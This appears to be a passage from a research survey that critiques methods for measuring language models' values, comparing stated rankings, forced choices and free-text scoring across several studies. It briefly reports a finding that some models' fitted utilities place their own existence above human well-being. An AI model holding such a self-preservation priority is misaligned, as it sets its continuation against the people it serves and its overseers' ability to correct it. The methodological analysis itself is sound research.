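The rank correlation between stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chiu and colleagues conclude that asking models about their values does not effectively predict their choices in risky situations. With 16 values, the rough 95% intervals are −0.58 to 0.40 for GPT-4o and −0.70 to 0.21 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results are therefore compatible with no relation or a moderate one in either direction, and don't establish that the models' choices reverse their stated priorities.

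Privacy had the largest practical discrepancy. Both models ranked it 14th when asked and first in their choices. One possible reason is that the definition of privacy used for the labels also covers "maintaining appropriate boundaries", so a model that refuses to exceed its authority could be counted as choosing privacy. Adding the definitions to the questions about stated values left the stated rankings almost unchanged (correlations of 0.976 and 0.991 with the originals). The discrepancy is therefore unlikely to come from how the models understood the words, but it could still come from how the actions were labeled.

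Chiu and colleagues also measured how stable each ranking was, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Model | Stated ranking, five wordings | Revealed ranking, five contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.550 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.692 |

They take this as evidence that choices are a more reliable measure than self-reports. But the two columns measure stability under different changes. The stated questions varied in wording and sometimes in meaning. For example, one asks which value is more important, and another asks which value the model favours in practice. The dilemmas varied in setting, such as healthcare or education, but kept the same instruction and answer format. A fair comparison would reword both tasks.

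A general tendency to choose inaction could also make the revealed rankings look stable. Action 1 is always to do something, and Action 2 is not to do it. In several of the published examples, Action 1 is the risky or dishonest course. If a model tended to pick Action 2 for any reason, its choices would keep counting toward the values attached to restraint, whatever the setting.

Chiu and colleagues recalculated the ratings for ten models according to whether a value concerned humans or other AI systems, and the rankings changed considerably. On average, justice ranked 6.9 places higher and privacy 5.9 places higher when they concerned humans, while communication ranked 6.3 places lower and truthfulness 3.8 places lower. Having a model reason more made little difference to its rankings, and models of different sizes in the same family usually had similar rankings.

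The best evidence that the revealed rankings carry useful information is their correlation with scores on HarmBench, a separate test of how well models resist requests for help with harmful activities such as cybercrime. Across 28 models, higher ratings for privacy, truthfulness and respect were associated with safer scores (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), and higher ratings for care, learning and sustainability with less safe ones (−0.48 to −0.55). Six of the 16 values had significant correlations, compared with about one expected by chance. Many of the models are related, so these results are less certain than they would be with 28 independent models. Chiu and colleagues obtained stated rankings for only two models, so their study does not show whether stated rankings would predict HarmBench scores less well than revealed rankings do.

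### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

Both tasks in LitmusValues require the model to pick a side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model doesn't have to. They used the same 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas with 24 models, and in some conditions added two possible answers, one that both options are equal and one that it depends or the model can't decide. They call these answers neutral and leave them out of the rankings.

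| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings | Its relation to model capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models | −0.20 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher in general | 0.58 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, agreement between the stated and revealed value rankings rose from about 0.2 when the model had to answer in both tasks to about 0.7 when it could abstain from questions about its stated values. The revealed ranking came from its forced choices in the dilemmas both times, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the stated ranking.

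The last column covers the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. When models must answer throughout, more capable models show no sign of acting more consistently with their stated values. When models can abstain in the stated task, capability and consistency have a significant rank correlation (p = 0.02), although the Pearson correlation is weaker (0.42, p = 0.11). A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about capable models by changing the permitted answers.

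Differences in question wording may account for some of the increase. Mahajan and colleagues' questions with neutral options ask which value should generally take priority when two conflict. Chiu and colleagues' questions vary more in wording, and not all of them mention a conflict. Mahajan and colleagues describe their forced condition as a reproduction of the original procedure. If it kept the original wordings, their two conditions differed in the questions as well as the permitted answers. The cleanest test would ask identical questions with and without the neutral options.

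In the stated task, models gave neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, with Qwen-3-8B mostly answering that it depends. Model families differed more in the dilemmas. The Llama models mostly still chose an action, Gemma-3-4B called the actions equal about 70% of the time, and versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers in almost every dilemma.

### What remains after discarding neutral answers

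Discarding neutral answers can raise the correlation between a model's stated ranking and its dilemma choices even when those choices stay the same. For example, a model might put truthfulness and privacy firmly above creativity but have no firm preference between the two. If it must choose, it picks truthfulness, so its stated order is truthfulness, privacy, creativity. Its dilemma choices give the order privacy, truthfulness, creativity, and the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.5. If the model may answer "it depends", truthfulness and privacy tie at the top and the correlation rises to 0.87. The model's firm priorities match its choices in both cases. The first correlation is lower because the model had to rank truthfulness against privacy.

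The same procedure can also distort a ranking. Mahajan and colleagues rank stated values by the share of decisive comparisons that each value wins. Suppose a model gives a decisive answer about care only when the alternative is creativity, and it chooses care. Care then has a win rate of 100%. If privacy wins 14 of 15 decisive comparisons, its win rate is 93%, so it ranks below care even though the model has chosen it over far more values. A method such as Elo, which accounts for which values each one was compared with, would partly correct this.

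The more serious problem with the dilemmas is how little data remains once neutral answers are excluded. Mahajan and colleagues drop models whose neutrality rate is above 99%, so a model's ranking of 16 values could be based on little more than 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas. Even at a rate of 95%, only 150 dilemmas remain. A value at stake in 600 of the original dilemmas would be at stake in about 30 of those 150, and the standard error of its win rate would grow from roughly 2 percentage points to 9. If most true win rates lie between 40% and 60%, sampling error would change much of the ranking.

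The remaining dilemmas are also unlikely to be a random sample. A model will probably answer decisively when one action is clearly better, for instance when lying would bring little benefit. Its choices in these cases depend heavily on the details of the story and reveal little about how it would resolve a close conflict between the same values. The stated ranking is then based on pairs of values where one has a clear general priority, while the revealed ranking is based on situations with a clear answer.

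A correlation near zero can therefore arise in several ways. The model's stated priorities may be unrelated to its choices. It may treat most conflicts as balanced, leaving no ranking to compare. Or the few decisive choices may be too noisy to recover an existing ranking. Negative correlations for individual models are also unsurprising, because two unrelated rankings of 16 values will often have a correlation of −0.2 or −0.3. To show that a model's choices oppose its stated values, a researcher would need a clearly negative correlation that recurs with new dilemmas, and enough decisive answers to establish both rankings.

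Dropping neutral answers also treats "equal" and "it depends" as the same reply. "Equal" suggests that the model gives both values the same weight, while "it depends" is compatible with strong priorities that change with the case, such as putting privacy first for medical records and care first when a child is in danger. Mahajan and colleagues exclude both because keeping them would create many ties, which make rank correlations hard to use. But a tie is the right result for a model that has no preference. Scoring "equal" as half a win for each value would keep that information, and reporting "it depends" separately would show how much of the profile varies with the situation.

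Mahajan and colleagues treat this variation as a reason to model neutrality directly. They also tried to make the models' choices match their stated rankings by putting each model's ranking into its instructions and telling it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. Agreement improved modestly in a few small models, such as Ministral-3B, but often fell, and did so consistently in the Claude family. The models may have failed to follow the instruction. They may also have followed it but differed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on which values each action served, in which case even following the ranking perfectly would not produce agreement. Asking the models to label the actions themselves would help separate these explanations.

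### General principles and particular cases

A model's stated principle and its concrete choices can also differ because the principle answers a general question and the choices answer specific ones. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about subjects such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, and paired each with several concrete cases. They used ten paraphrases of each general question to estimate how often a model endorses a principle, then compared this with how often its choices in the concrete cases followed the principle. The two probabilities differed by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

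Some of Gu and colleagues' examples are weak evidence of inconsistency. GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five. It declined to swerve into two people to spare five. They count this as a departure from a utilitarian principle, but agreeing that one life may be sacrificed to save five does not commit anyone to sacrificing two.

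Another general question was whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing partners, and GPT answered yes. When playing Peter, it chose the more attractive of two partners, and when playing Kate, it chose the one with the higher income. This difference is a sign of gender stereotyping. But Kate's choice cannot contradict GPT's general answer, which was a belief about what other people do, not the model's own preference.

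Forced choice causes a further problem in Gu and colleagues' test of occupational stereotypes. They first ask whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, then present a sentence about a nurse or an engineer and offer only "she" and "he" to complete it. A model that avoids assuming a gender would naturally write "they", but the test doesn't offer that answer.

Gu and colleagues also compare models using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. GPT averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424, and they infer that context has a deeper effect on GPT's principles. This inference may be too strong, because the measure is especially sensitive when the stated answer is close to certain. With natural logarithms, a fall in support for a principle from 90% to 50% gives 0.51, while an equal fall of 40 percentage points from 70% to 30%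 gives 0.34. GPT could have the higher score simply because it answered the general questions more emphatically.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, even though the prompts asked it to choose, but it usually chose in the concrete cases. Gu and colleagues excluded it from the comparison because they could not tell which principles it favoured, so their averages cover only the two models that did choose in the general questions.

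*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), by Andy Liu and colleagues, studied conflicts between values with and without fixed options. According to Mahajan and colleagues' summary, models moved from "protective" to "personal" values when they could write open answers instead of making a binary choice. Noise alone cannot explain this change in which values rank higher, but the scorer that labels the open answers may contribute to it.

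Liu and colleagues also had more success than Mahajan and colleagues in steering models with a ranking of values. According to Mahajan and colleagues, steering in the Liu study improved alignment with the ranking by about 23% for a set of three values but only about 4% for a set of six. Mahajan and colleagues' own failure with 16 values fits this pattern of smaller gains with larger sets, though the two studies also used different models and scenarios.

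### The dispute over forced choice

Researchers had noted that measured values depend on the instrument before they began to compare stated and revealed rankings. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, which uses answers to 62 statements to place respondents on an economic and a social axis. Most earlier studies had forced models to use the test's multiple-choice format. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when not forced, and different answers again when the format was open-ended. The answers also changed with paraphrasing and with how the prompt forced a choice. The researchers objected to the test partly because people rarely ask chatbots survey questions, which limits its relevance.

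*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the test for large comparisons. It concedes that fixed options miss much of what a model would say in open-ended reasoning, but argues that they give a consistent and manageable measure. It also cites Rozado (2024), who found that models lean in the same political direction across a range of questionnaires. This is a much weaker result than agreement on a full profile of views, because a model can land on the left in every test while its answers on particular issues change. Tests that share a fixed-choice format may also share its errors.

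Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, extended the criticism to surveys of models' cultural values. They tested whether apparent alignment with a culture comes from the model or from the design of the evaluation, whether alignment on a few issues predicts alignment on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They concluded that survey-based methods have significant limitations, and their title suggests they think the test itself produces much of the apparent cultural preference.

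Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from forced choices. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

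P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. A good fit means that one scale of utilities can account for many separate choices.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The rate was below 1% in the largest models and generally fell as models became more capable. They infer that language models develop coherent value systems, some of which include disturbing values, such as placing the model's own existence above human well-being.

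The low rate of cycles is strong evidence that large models do not choose at random in this format. It is weaker evidence of values, because any stable rule for ordering the options will also avoid cycles. For example, a model that always preferred the outcome with the more positive wording would be perfectly coherent. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, coherence within one format is closer to reliability than to validity. Khan and colleagues question whether results hold when the evaluation design changes, and a model could pass either test while failing the other.

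The format also affects how decisive a model appears. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident choices as one sign that a model has preferences across many outcomes, although they acknowledge that decisiveness alone does not show coherence. Without a neutral option, a model that would have answered "it depends" may pick the same outcome every time and so appear confident. Position bias has the opposite effect. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers combine both orders of the options, so it looks indifferent. Combining the orders stops the bias from favouring either outcome, but it can't show whether the bias concealed a preference.

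Much of the disagreement is about what a neutral answer means. Gu and colleagues suspect that Claude's neutrality is a superficial result of training designed to avoid criticism. If so, forcing an answer could uncover a priority that the model would act on. If the model has no settled priority, forcing an answer creates one that depends on the wording or the order of the options. When researchers repeat the forced comparison with new wordings and reversed options, a concealed priority should keep producing the same answer, whereas one created by the format should change with it.

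Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest indirectly that forced answers to stated questions about abstract values add more noise than information. Leaving out the comparisons on which models abstained brought the stated rankings closer to the forced dilemma choices. If forced answers to those comparisons had expressed priorities that also guided the choices, leaving them out should have done little to improve agreement and might have reduced it. This argument does not apply to the dilemmas, where the forced choices were the ones that agreed with the stated rankings.

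## Values inferred from free text

A model that answers in its own words can explain what a decision depends on, but a scorer has to turn the answer into numbers. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced one procedure for this, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), and tested it on people's blogs as well as on language models.

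### From an answer to a score

For a language model, GPV has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes five open questions for each value. Its instructions ask for dilemmas that set values against each other, and for a request that the model justify its answer.
2. The model answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo splits the answer into short statements. Each should express a single view of the author's and make sense on its own.
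3. A scorer called ValueLlama, which the team made by training Llama 3 8B further, compares every statement with every value. If it puts the probability that the statement is relevant above 0.5, it estimates the probabilities that the statement supports the value, opposes it or needs more context. When "support" or "oppose" comes out on top, the score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. Otherwise there is no score.
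4. The average of these scores is the model's score for the value, from -1 to 1.

One of the questions for self-direction describes a team project on which the model has its own vision, and asks whether it would follow its own path or the team's plan. Suppose a model replies that original thinking improves a project, that it would nevertheless go along with the team, and that it is important to finish the work well. With invented probabilities, the scoring could look like this:

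| Statement | Self-direction | Conformity | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original thinking improves a project | 0.94 − 0.04 = +0.90 | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| I would go along with the team's plan | 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50 | 0.88 − 0.08 = +0.80 | Not relevant |
| It is important to finish the work well | Not relevant | Not relevant | 0.93 − 0.03 = +0.90 |
| Average | +0.20 | +0.80 | +0.90 |

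Achievement ranks first because of a single statement. Each value's average includes only the statements relevant to that value, so a value that a model supports once can score as high as one it supports a hundred times. In the published results, GPT-4 Turbo scores 1.00 for spirituality, 0.93 for benevolence and 0.08 for independence. The spirituality score means that the model almost always supported spirituality when the subject came up. It is weak evidence that the model values spirituality more than benevolence, although Ye and colleagues define the scores as the relative importance of each value.

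The team checked the scorer and the splitting step separately. On 200 questionnaire items not seen in training, the scorer, ValueLlama, was right about relevance 90.0% of the time and about direction 91.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Four annotators trained in psychology examined 88 statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from blogs, and judged that about 90% expressed a value and described the author accurately. Neither check used the models' own answers. The questionnaire items are easier to score because psychologists write them to express one value clearly, whereas a chatbot's answer to a dilemma is often full of qualifications.

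### The test on human blogs

Ye and colleagues applied the last three steps to 791 blogs. They report that 86.6% of ValueLlama's judgements had the same direction as the blogger's average for that value, which they take as a sign of stability. But most bloggers support the same values. By the published counts, a rule that ignores the author and always predicts the more common direction for each value (support for achievement, opposition to conformity) would be right 84.5% of the time. For the language models, 86.8% of judgements matched the model's average and the same rule would be right 86.5% of the time, so knowing which model wrote a statement hardly helps to predict its direction.

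A harder test compared GPV with the Personal Values Dictionary, which counts words that psychologists associate with each value. For the same value, the two methods correlated at between 0.00 and 0.14. Ye and colleagues concede that the correlations are not strong but say they follow the expected pattern. However, the results fall well short of Campbell and Fiske's second requirement. For example, the dictionary's score for power correlated at 0.13 with GPV's score for achievement but hardly at all with GPV's score for power. Schwartz's two questionnaires agreed much better (0.44 to 0.70), even though the dictionary and GPV were applied to the same text, which should have made agreement easier.

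The error could lie in the dictionary. In one blog post, a pupil is delighted by a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam. Only GPV detects achievement in the post. The dictionary also counts the word "money" towards power, though the pupil expresses no wish for wealth. However, Ye and colleagues selected this example to illustrate GPV's strengths, and they had no questionnaire answers from the bloggers to show which method was more accurate in general.

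Two other results are more favourable. When the researchers mapped the correlations among the values, most values that are neighbours on Schwartz's circle lay near each other, although the conservation values were further from the rest than the theory implies. Men and women also each scored higher on the values that their own sex had emphasised in earlier surveys, but this difference between group averages does not show that GPV measures an individual blogger accurately.

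### GPV and questionnaires on the same models

Ye and colleagues then compared GPV with ValueBench and a set of human questionnaires, including the PVQ-40, on 17 models. The models included GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and six sizes of Qwen1.5, and all are now several generations old. ValueBench turns questionnaire items into requests for advice, such as whether one should believe that everyone deserves equal rights, and has another model rate how far the reply leans towards "yes".

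With GPV, the correlations across models mostly followed the circle, positive for neighbouring values and negative for distant ones. With the other two instruments, nearly all the correlations were positive, which points to response bias. Centring did not bring them into line with the theory. The team also looked at pairs of similar values from different inventories:

| Pair of values | Questionnaires | ValueBench | GPV |
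|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance, discomfort with ambiguity | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| Individualism, self-direction | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.61 |
| Indulgence, hedonism | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| Concern for others, benevolence | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.57 |

GPV is "more valid" here in the sense that its scores fit psychological theory better, but that fit may come from the scorer. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama learned in training how values correlate and uses this to produce more coherent scores. If it has learned that people who value independence also tend to like excitement, it may score statements about independence as support for stimulation too. The two scores would then rise and fall together across models regardless of what the models had written. The same objection applies to the table, since ValueLlama scores both values in a pair from the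 same statements, while a questionnaire has separate items for each. Having people label the models' answers would show whether the circular arrangement of values is present in the text.

The last criterion was whether a value profile predicts which of two models is safer according to SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. A simple classifier was right 85.6% of the time with GPV scores, 67.8% with ValueBench and 56.7% with questionnaires, where guessing gives 50%. GPV used the models' answers to 100 prompts from the benchmark's own data, so its scores, unlike those from the questionnaires, drew on responses to harmful requests. These are each instrument's best results with any combination of four value inventories; with Schwartz's values alone, GPV reached 73%. Each test set contained only four models, or six pairs, which helps to explain standard deviations of 14 to 26 percentage points.

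In the published scores for Schwartz's ten values, the rank correlation between a model's PVQ-40 questionnaire profile and its GPV profile is 0.49 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.25 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. The two models' GPV profiles correlate with each other at 0.95, and their questionnaire profiles at 0.82. Each model's profile is therefore closer to the other model's profile on the same instrument than to its own on the other instrument, as in the study by Huang and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo's two profiles differ most on stimulation, which ranks eighth on the questionnaire and ties for first in GPV.

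### Short decisions and long answers

GPV uses free answers and the PVQ uses ratings, but their questions also differ. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) kept the dilemmas the same and varied the length of the answer. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions.

The main source of questions was DailyDilemmas, a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. The dataset links disclosure to honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and it links keeping quiet to self, independence and privacy. The dataset includes 301 values in total.

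For the short answers, a model replied only "Action 1" or "Action 2". Nair and Wang converted the choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a method for rating players in team games. Each value is a player, and the values behind an action form a team whose strength is the sum of its members' ratings. When the model chooses an action, the ratings of the values behind it rise and the ratings of the values behind the other action fall.

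Adding up each team's ratings causes a problem when one team has more values. In Nair and Wang's worked example, a team of five values that includes honesty faces a team of two, privacy and independence. Every value starts at 25, so the teams start at 125 and 50. The model chooses the larger team, and because TrueSkill already predicted that result, each rating moves by only 0.013. Under TrueSkill's standard settings, which reproduce the published 0.013, each rating would have moved by about 9.5 if the model had chosen privacy and independence. So a value's rating depends partly on how many other values the dataset lists beside it.

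For the long answers, the models had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the action they agreed with and putting the values they preferred first. GPT-4o then assigned values to each argument. A value's preference score is based on the position where it first appears, divided by the number of arguments and averaged across answers. If privacy first appears in the second of ten arguments in one answer and in the seventh of ten in another, its average position is 0.45. Nair and Wang reverse the sign so that earlier values score higher.

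On DailyDilemmas, the correlation between the short-answer and long-answer preferences was weak at all three lengths. Further training raised it modestly, and least for Mistral and OLMo. Noise in the answers may explain part of the weak correlation, because OLMo's order of values was inconsistent even between repeated long answers to the same questions. Sampling error from having few values cannot explain it, because with 301 values instead of ten, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of only about 0.11 in either direction.

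The long answers also agreed only weakly with one another when the required number of arguments changed. Preferences from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to those from 5. Nair and Wang repeated this comparison with 63 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on broader topics such as crime and automation. One question asks how important it is for gun owners without children to warn visitors who bring children that there are guns in the house. Answers of different lengths generally agreed less on OpinionQA than on DailyDilemmas. OpinionQA does not link its answers to values, so the researchers could not use it to compare short decisions with long answers.

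Part of the mismatch on DailyDilemmas probably arises because both methods credit values in groups. Suppose a model advises Emma to disclose her condition because honesty matters more than privacy, and adds in its first argument that disclosure takes courage and invites compassion. GPT-4o may label that argument with honesty, courage and compassion, which then tie for first place. As in LitmusValues, the choice of action also counts as a win for every value behind it, including love, which the model never mentioned. Neither score distinguishes honesty, which decided the choice, from the other values. Using many dilemmas with different combinations of values can eventually separate them, but this works less well for values that usually appear together.

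Another weakness of the position score, which GPV shares, is that it averages only over answers in which a value appears. A value that a model mentions once, in its first argument, therefore outranks one that it mentions in every dilemma, usually in its third argument.

### Mention, support and priority

A scorer can look for which values a text mentions, which it supports, and which it prioritizes. For example, a shorter reply to the question about the team project might be, "Original thinking matters, and so does a united team. I would follow the team's plan." The reply mentions and supports both self-direction and conformity, but only the last sentence shows that it prioritizes conformity in this case.

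If a scorer treats any mention of a value as support for it, a reply that condemns a manager's hunger for status will raise the score for power. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the presence of a value from support for it. Nair and Wang, for example, quote a reply from Qwen2 7B that describes forgiveness and a less confrontational approach to a friend who takes advantage of one's hospitality, but then objects that this approach is not fully consistent with trust and respect. A scorer that only detects topics would record conflict avoidance as one of the model's values.

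Another error is to treat how strongly a model supports a value as a measure of how it ranks that value against others. Chatbots tend to speak well of most things people value, so a measure of average support can give many values nearly the same high score, and small differences in phrasing then determine their order. Two models could both praise privacy and safety in every answer and still give opposite advice whenever those values conflict.

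The reverse mistake is to record that a model opposes a value when it only put another value first. Someone who keeps a friend's secret, for example, has not rejected honesty. ValueLlama might well make this mistake with "I would follow the team's plan", which lowered the score for self-direction in the worked example above.

Unscored answers are also a problem. When Chetvergov and colleagues ran ValueLlama on models' free answers to everyday and AI-related dilemmas, it gave no score on any of Schwartz's values for about 47% of the answers, and other scorers often labelled the same answers differently. Chetvergov and colleagues treat the unscored answers as missing. Treating them as neutral would pull every profile towards zero.

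A scorer could measure the priority of one value over another more directly by labelling pairs, such as "conformity over self-direction", whenever an answer resolves a conflict between two values. This requires questions that create such conflicts, and the choice of conflicts will affect the resulting value profile. GPT-4o's question about the team project sets self-direction against conformity, so a model that defends its own idea may lose points for conformity. All 17 models in Ye and colleagues' study scored negatively for conformity. Questions in which conforming meant, for example, keeping quiet in a hospital ward might have produced positive scores.

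The questions also determine how much evidence there is for each value. Across the 17 models, ValueLlama made 7,188 scored judgements about achievement but only 201 about power, or about 12 per model. GPT-4 Turbo's score of −0.24 for power may therefore rest on only a few sentences. Nair and Wang's prompt also influences the result, because they use it to instruct the model to arrange its arguments by its own value preferences. The order is then partly a self-report, and a model that ignores the instruction will appear to have different priorities in its long answers. Researchers could estimate the influence of the questions by having several people and models each write a set for the same values, then checking whether the resulting profiles agree.

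## Ratings, choices and free answers on the same situations

Most studies described so far changed the task and the subject matter together, so either could explain why two profiles differed. In *STONIC*, an August 2026 preprint, Chetvergov and colleagues gave models the same situations in three tasks: rating, choosing and answering freely.

### What matching the situations rules out

The 5,144 situations come from four existing collections. AIRiskDilemmas supplied 3,000, DailyDilemmas 1,360 and MoralChoice, a set of short moral dilemmas, 680. Each situation in these three collections has two written responses. The other 104 come from Value Portrait, a collection of realistic situations with five responses each. People had rated those responses for similarity to their own thinking. The four collections count equally in the averages.

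The models completed three tasks:

- **Rating.** The model reads a situation with one response and says how similar it is to its own thoughts, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
- **Choice.** The model sees two responses, A and B, and picks the one closer to what it would do or endorse. It then sees the pair in reverse order.
- **Free answer.** The model sees only the situation and writes briefly what should be done and why.

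The panel has 35 configurations, each an open-weight model with fixed settings. Twenty are trained to follow instructions and 15 are base models. The models have between 7 and 35 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to the largest commercial models.

The situations clearly affect the measured values. In the free answers, benevolence ranks first on Value Portrait, security on AIRiskDilemmas and MoralChoice, and conformity on DailyDilemmas. Ratings from one collection and free answers from another could therefore give different profiles even if the task made no difference. STONIC uses the same situations for all three tasks, so the situations cannot explain a disagreement between the tasks, provided the valid answers also cover the same situations.

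The questions still differ, however, because the rating prompt calls for a description of the model's own thoughts and the free-answer prompt calls for advice on what should be done.

Chetvergov and colleagues also gave the models the PVQ-40, but its portraits do not match any of the situations. So if a model's PVQ profile differs from its free answers, the difference could come from the subject matter as well as from the task, the question or the scorer.

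### One situation in three tasks

In one example, GLM-4.7-Flash responded to a Value Portrait situation that apparently concerns the end of a marriage. In the rating task, it gave its highest score, an average of 4.50 out of 6, to a response about personal growth and a support network. In the choice task, it chose a different response in all eight comparisons, which paired that response with each of the other four in both orders. In its free answer, it recommended seeing a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources to regain control.

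The model's rating and choice conflict, because it consistently chose a response it had rated lower than another. The preference may have been slight, since even a slight preference would produce eight wins out of eight if it outweighed the effect of order. The free answer is less clearly inconsistent, because the model could recommend something that none of the five responses offered.

GLM-4.7-Flash also has three different profiles over all the situations. Stimulation and benevolence lead in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free answers. Some of the differences between scores are small. In the ratings, stimulation scores 0.026 and benevolence 0.022, so their order means little. The choice profile is also less complete, because only 53% of the model's choices were valid.

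### From ratings to choices

The simplest comparison in STONIC needs no scorer. For each pair of responses, a model gets 1 if it chooses the one it rated higher, 0 if it chooses the other, and 0.5 if it rated them equally. Subtracting 0.5 from the average gives zero for a model whose ratings are unrelated to its choices.

Seventeen configurations gave enough valid answers for an estimate, and all 17 had a positive result in every collection. Ten met all the conditions the researchers had set for reporting an effect. The median for these ten was 0.228, which corresponds to an agreement score of about 73%. This score probably understates how well unequal ratings predict choices, because ties count as half. For example, a model that rated both responses equally in 40% of the pairs would have to choose the higher-rated response in 88% of the others to reach 73%.

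Ratings also predicted choices in the other seven configurations, where the effects were positive and statistically significant. These configurations can therefore only have missed the requirement for at least 80% valid answers in every collection.

This result is more favourable than the weak correlations Huang and colleagues found between the PVQ-40 and choices. It suggests that some of the earlier gap arose because the two instruments asked about different things. But a model may rate a response highly and then choose it because it is sensible or well written, whatever value it expresses, so agreement between ratings and choices does not necessarily reflect a consistent value.

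### The effect of option order

Option order affected the choices of all 18 configurations that had enough valid answers for this test. Ten leaned towards A and eight towards B. Ministral 8B chose A about 66% of the time, and Llama 3 8B about 39%. Ignoring direction, the median lean was about 7.5 percentage points. With direction included, it was only 2 points towards A, because opposite leans cancel.

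The lean toward A also gives a minimum for how often order decided the result. A model that picks the same response in both orders picks A once and B once, so any excess of A must come from pairs in which it picked A both times. For Ministral 8B, an excess of 15.7 points over 50% means that order decided at least 31% of the pairs. The true share could be higher, because a model that picks A twice on some pairs and B twice on others may show no overall lean.

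*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) directly counted the pairs in which the order of the options decided the model's choice. The counts came from 27 earlier runs, in which models from 2024 or earlier chose between descriptions of products, papers or films. Order decided a median of 40% of the items, with a range from 8% to 84%.

The bias may come from an option's letter rather than its position. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which moving the letters to other positions changed little, while removing them reduced the bias considerably. In STONIC, A always comes first, so its results cannot separate the effect of the letter from that of the position.

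### Why models prefer their own answers

In another task, the models chose between their own free answer and each of the written responses, again in both orders. A model scored +1 if it picked its own answer both times, −1 if it picked the written response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the reporting conditions preferred their own answers, with scores from 0.508 to 0.932. The median was 0.790, so the typical model picked its own answer in both orders in at least 79% of the comparisons.

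Chetvergov and colleagues describe this as behavioural continuity between writing and choosing, though it may have little to do with values. The prewritten responses often commit to one side of a dilemma, while a free answer can combine the advantages of both, for example by telling a friend the truth but waiting for a better moment. Most models might prefer such an answer regardless of who wrote it.

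Answer length is another possible reason. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of models that grade medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in rank on one dataset, even among answers to the same question graded by the same judge.

The evidence that models favour text because it is their own is mixed. Żatuchin reanalysed experiments by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions. All five tended to prefer the model-written ones, but they chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. By contrast, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models as judges, found self-preference in most pairs where the judge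 and the writer were related models. It measured this by comparing the judges with human labels and six unrelated judges. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

STONIC did not have each model choose between another model's free answer and the written responses, a control that would settle the question for its own situations. If a model preferred the other model's answer as strongly as its own, the result would reflect the quality or style of free answers in general.

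### What the profile correlations compare

Chetvergov and colleagues obtained value profiles by scoring the written responses and the free answers with the GPV method, using ValueLlama as the scorer. They then computed the rank correlation between each model's profiles in different tasks.

| Profiles compared | Configurations | Median correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
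| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
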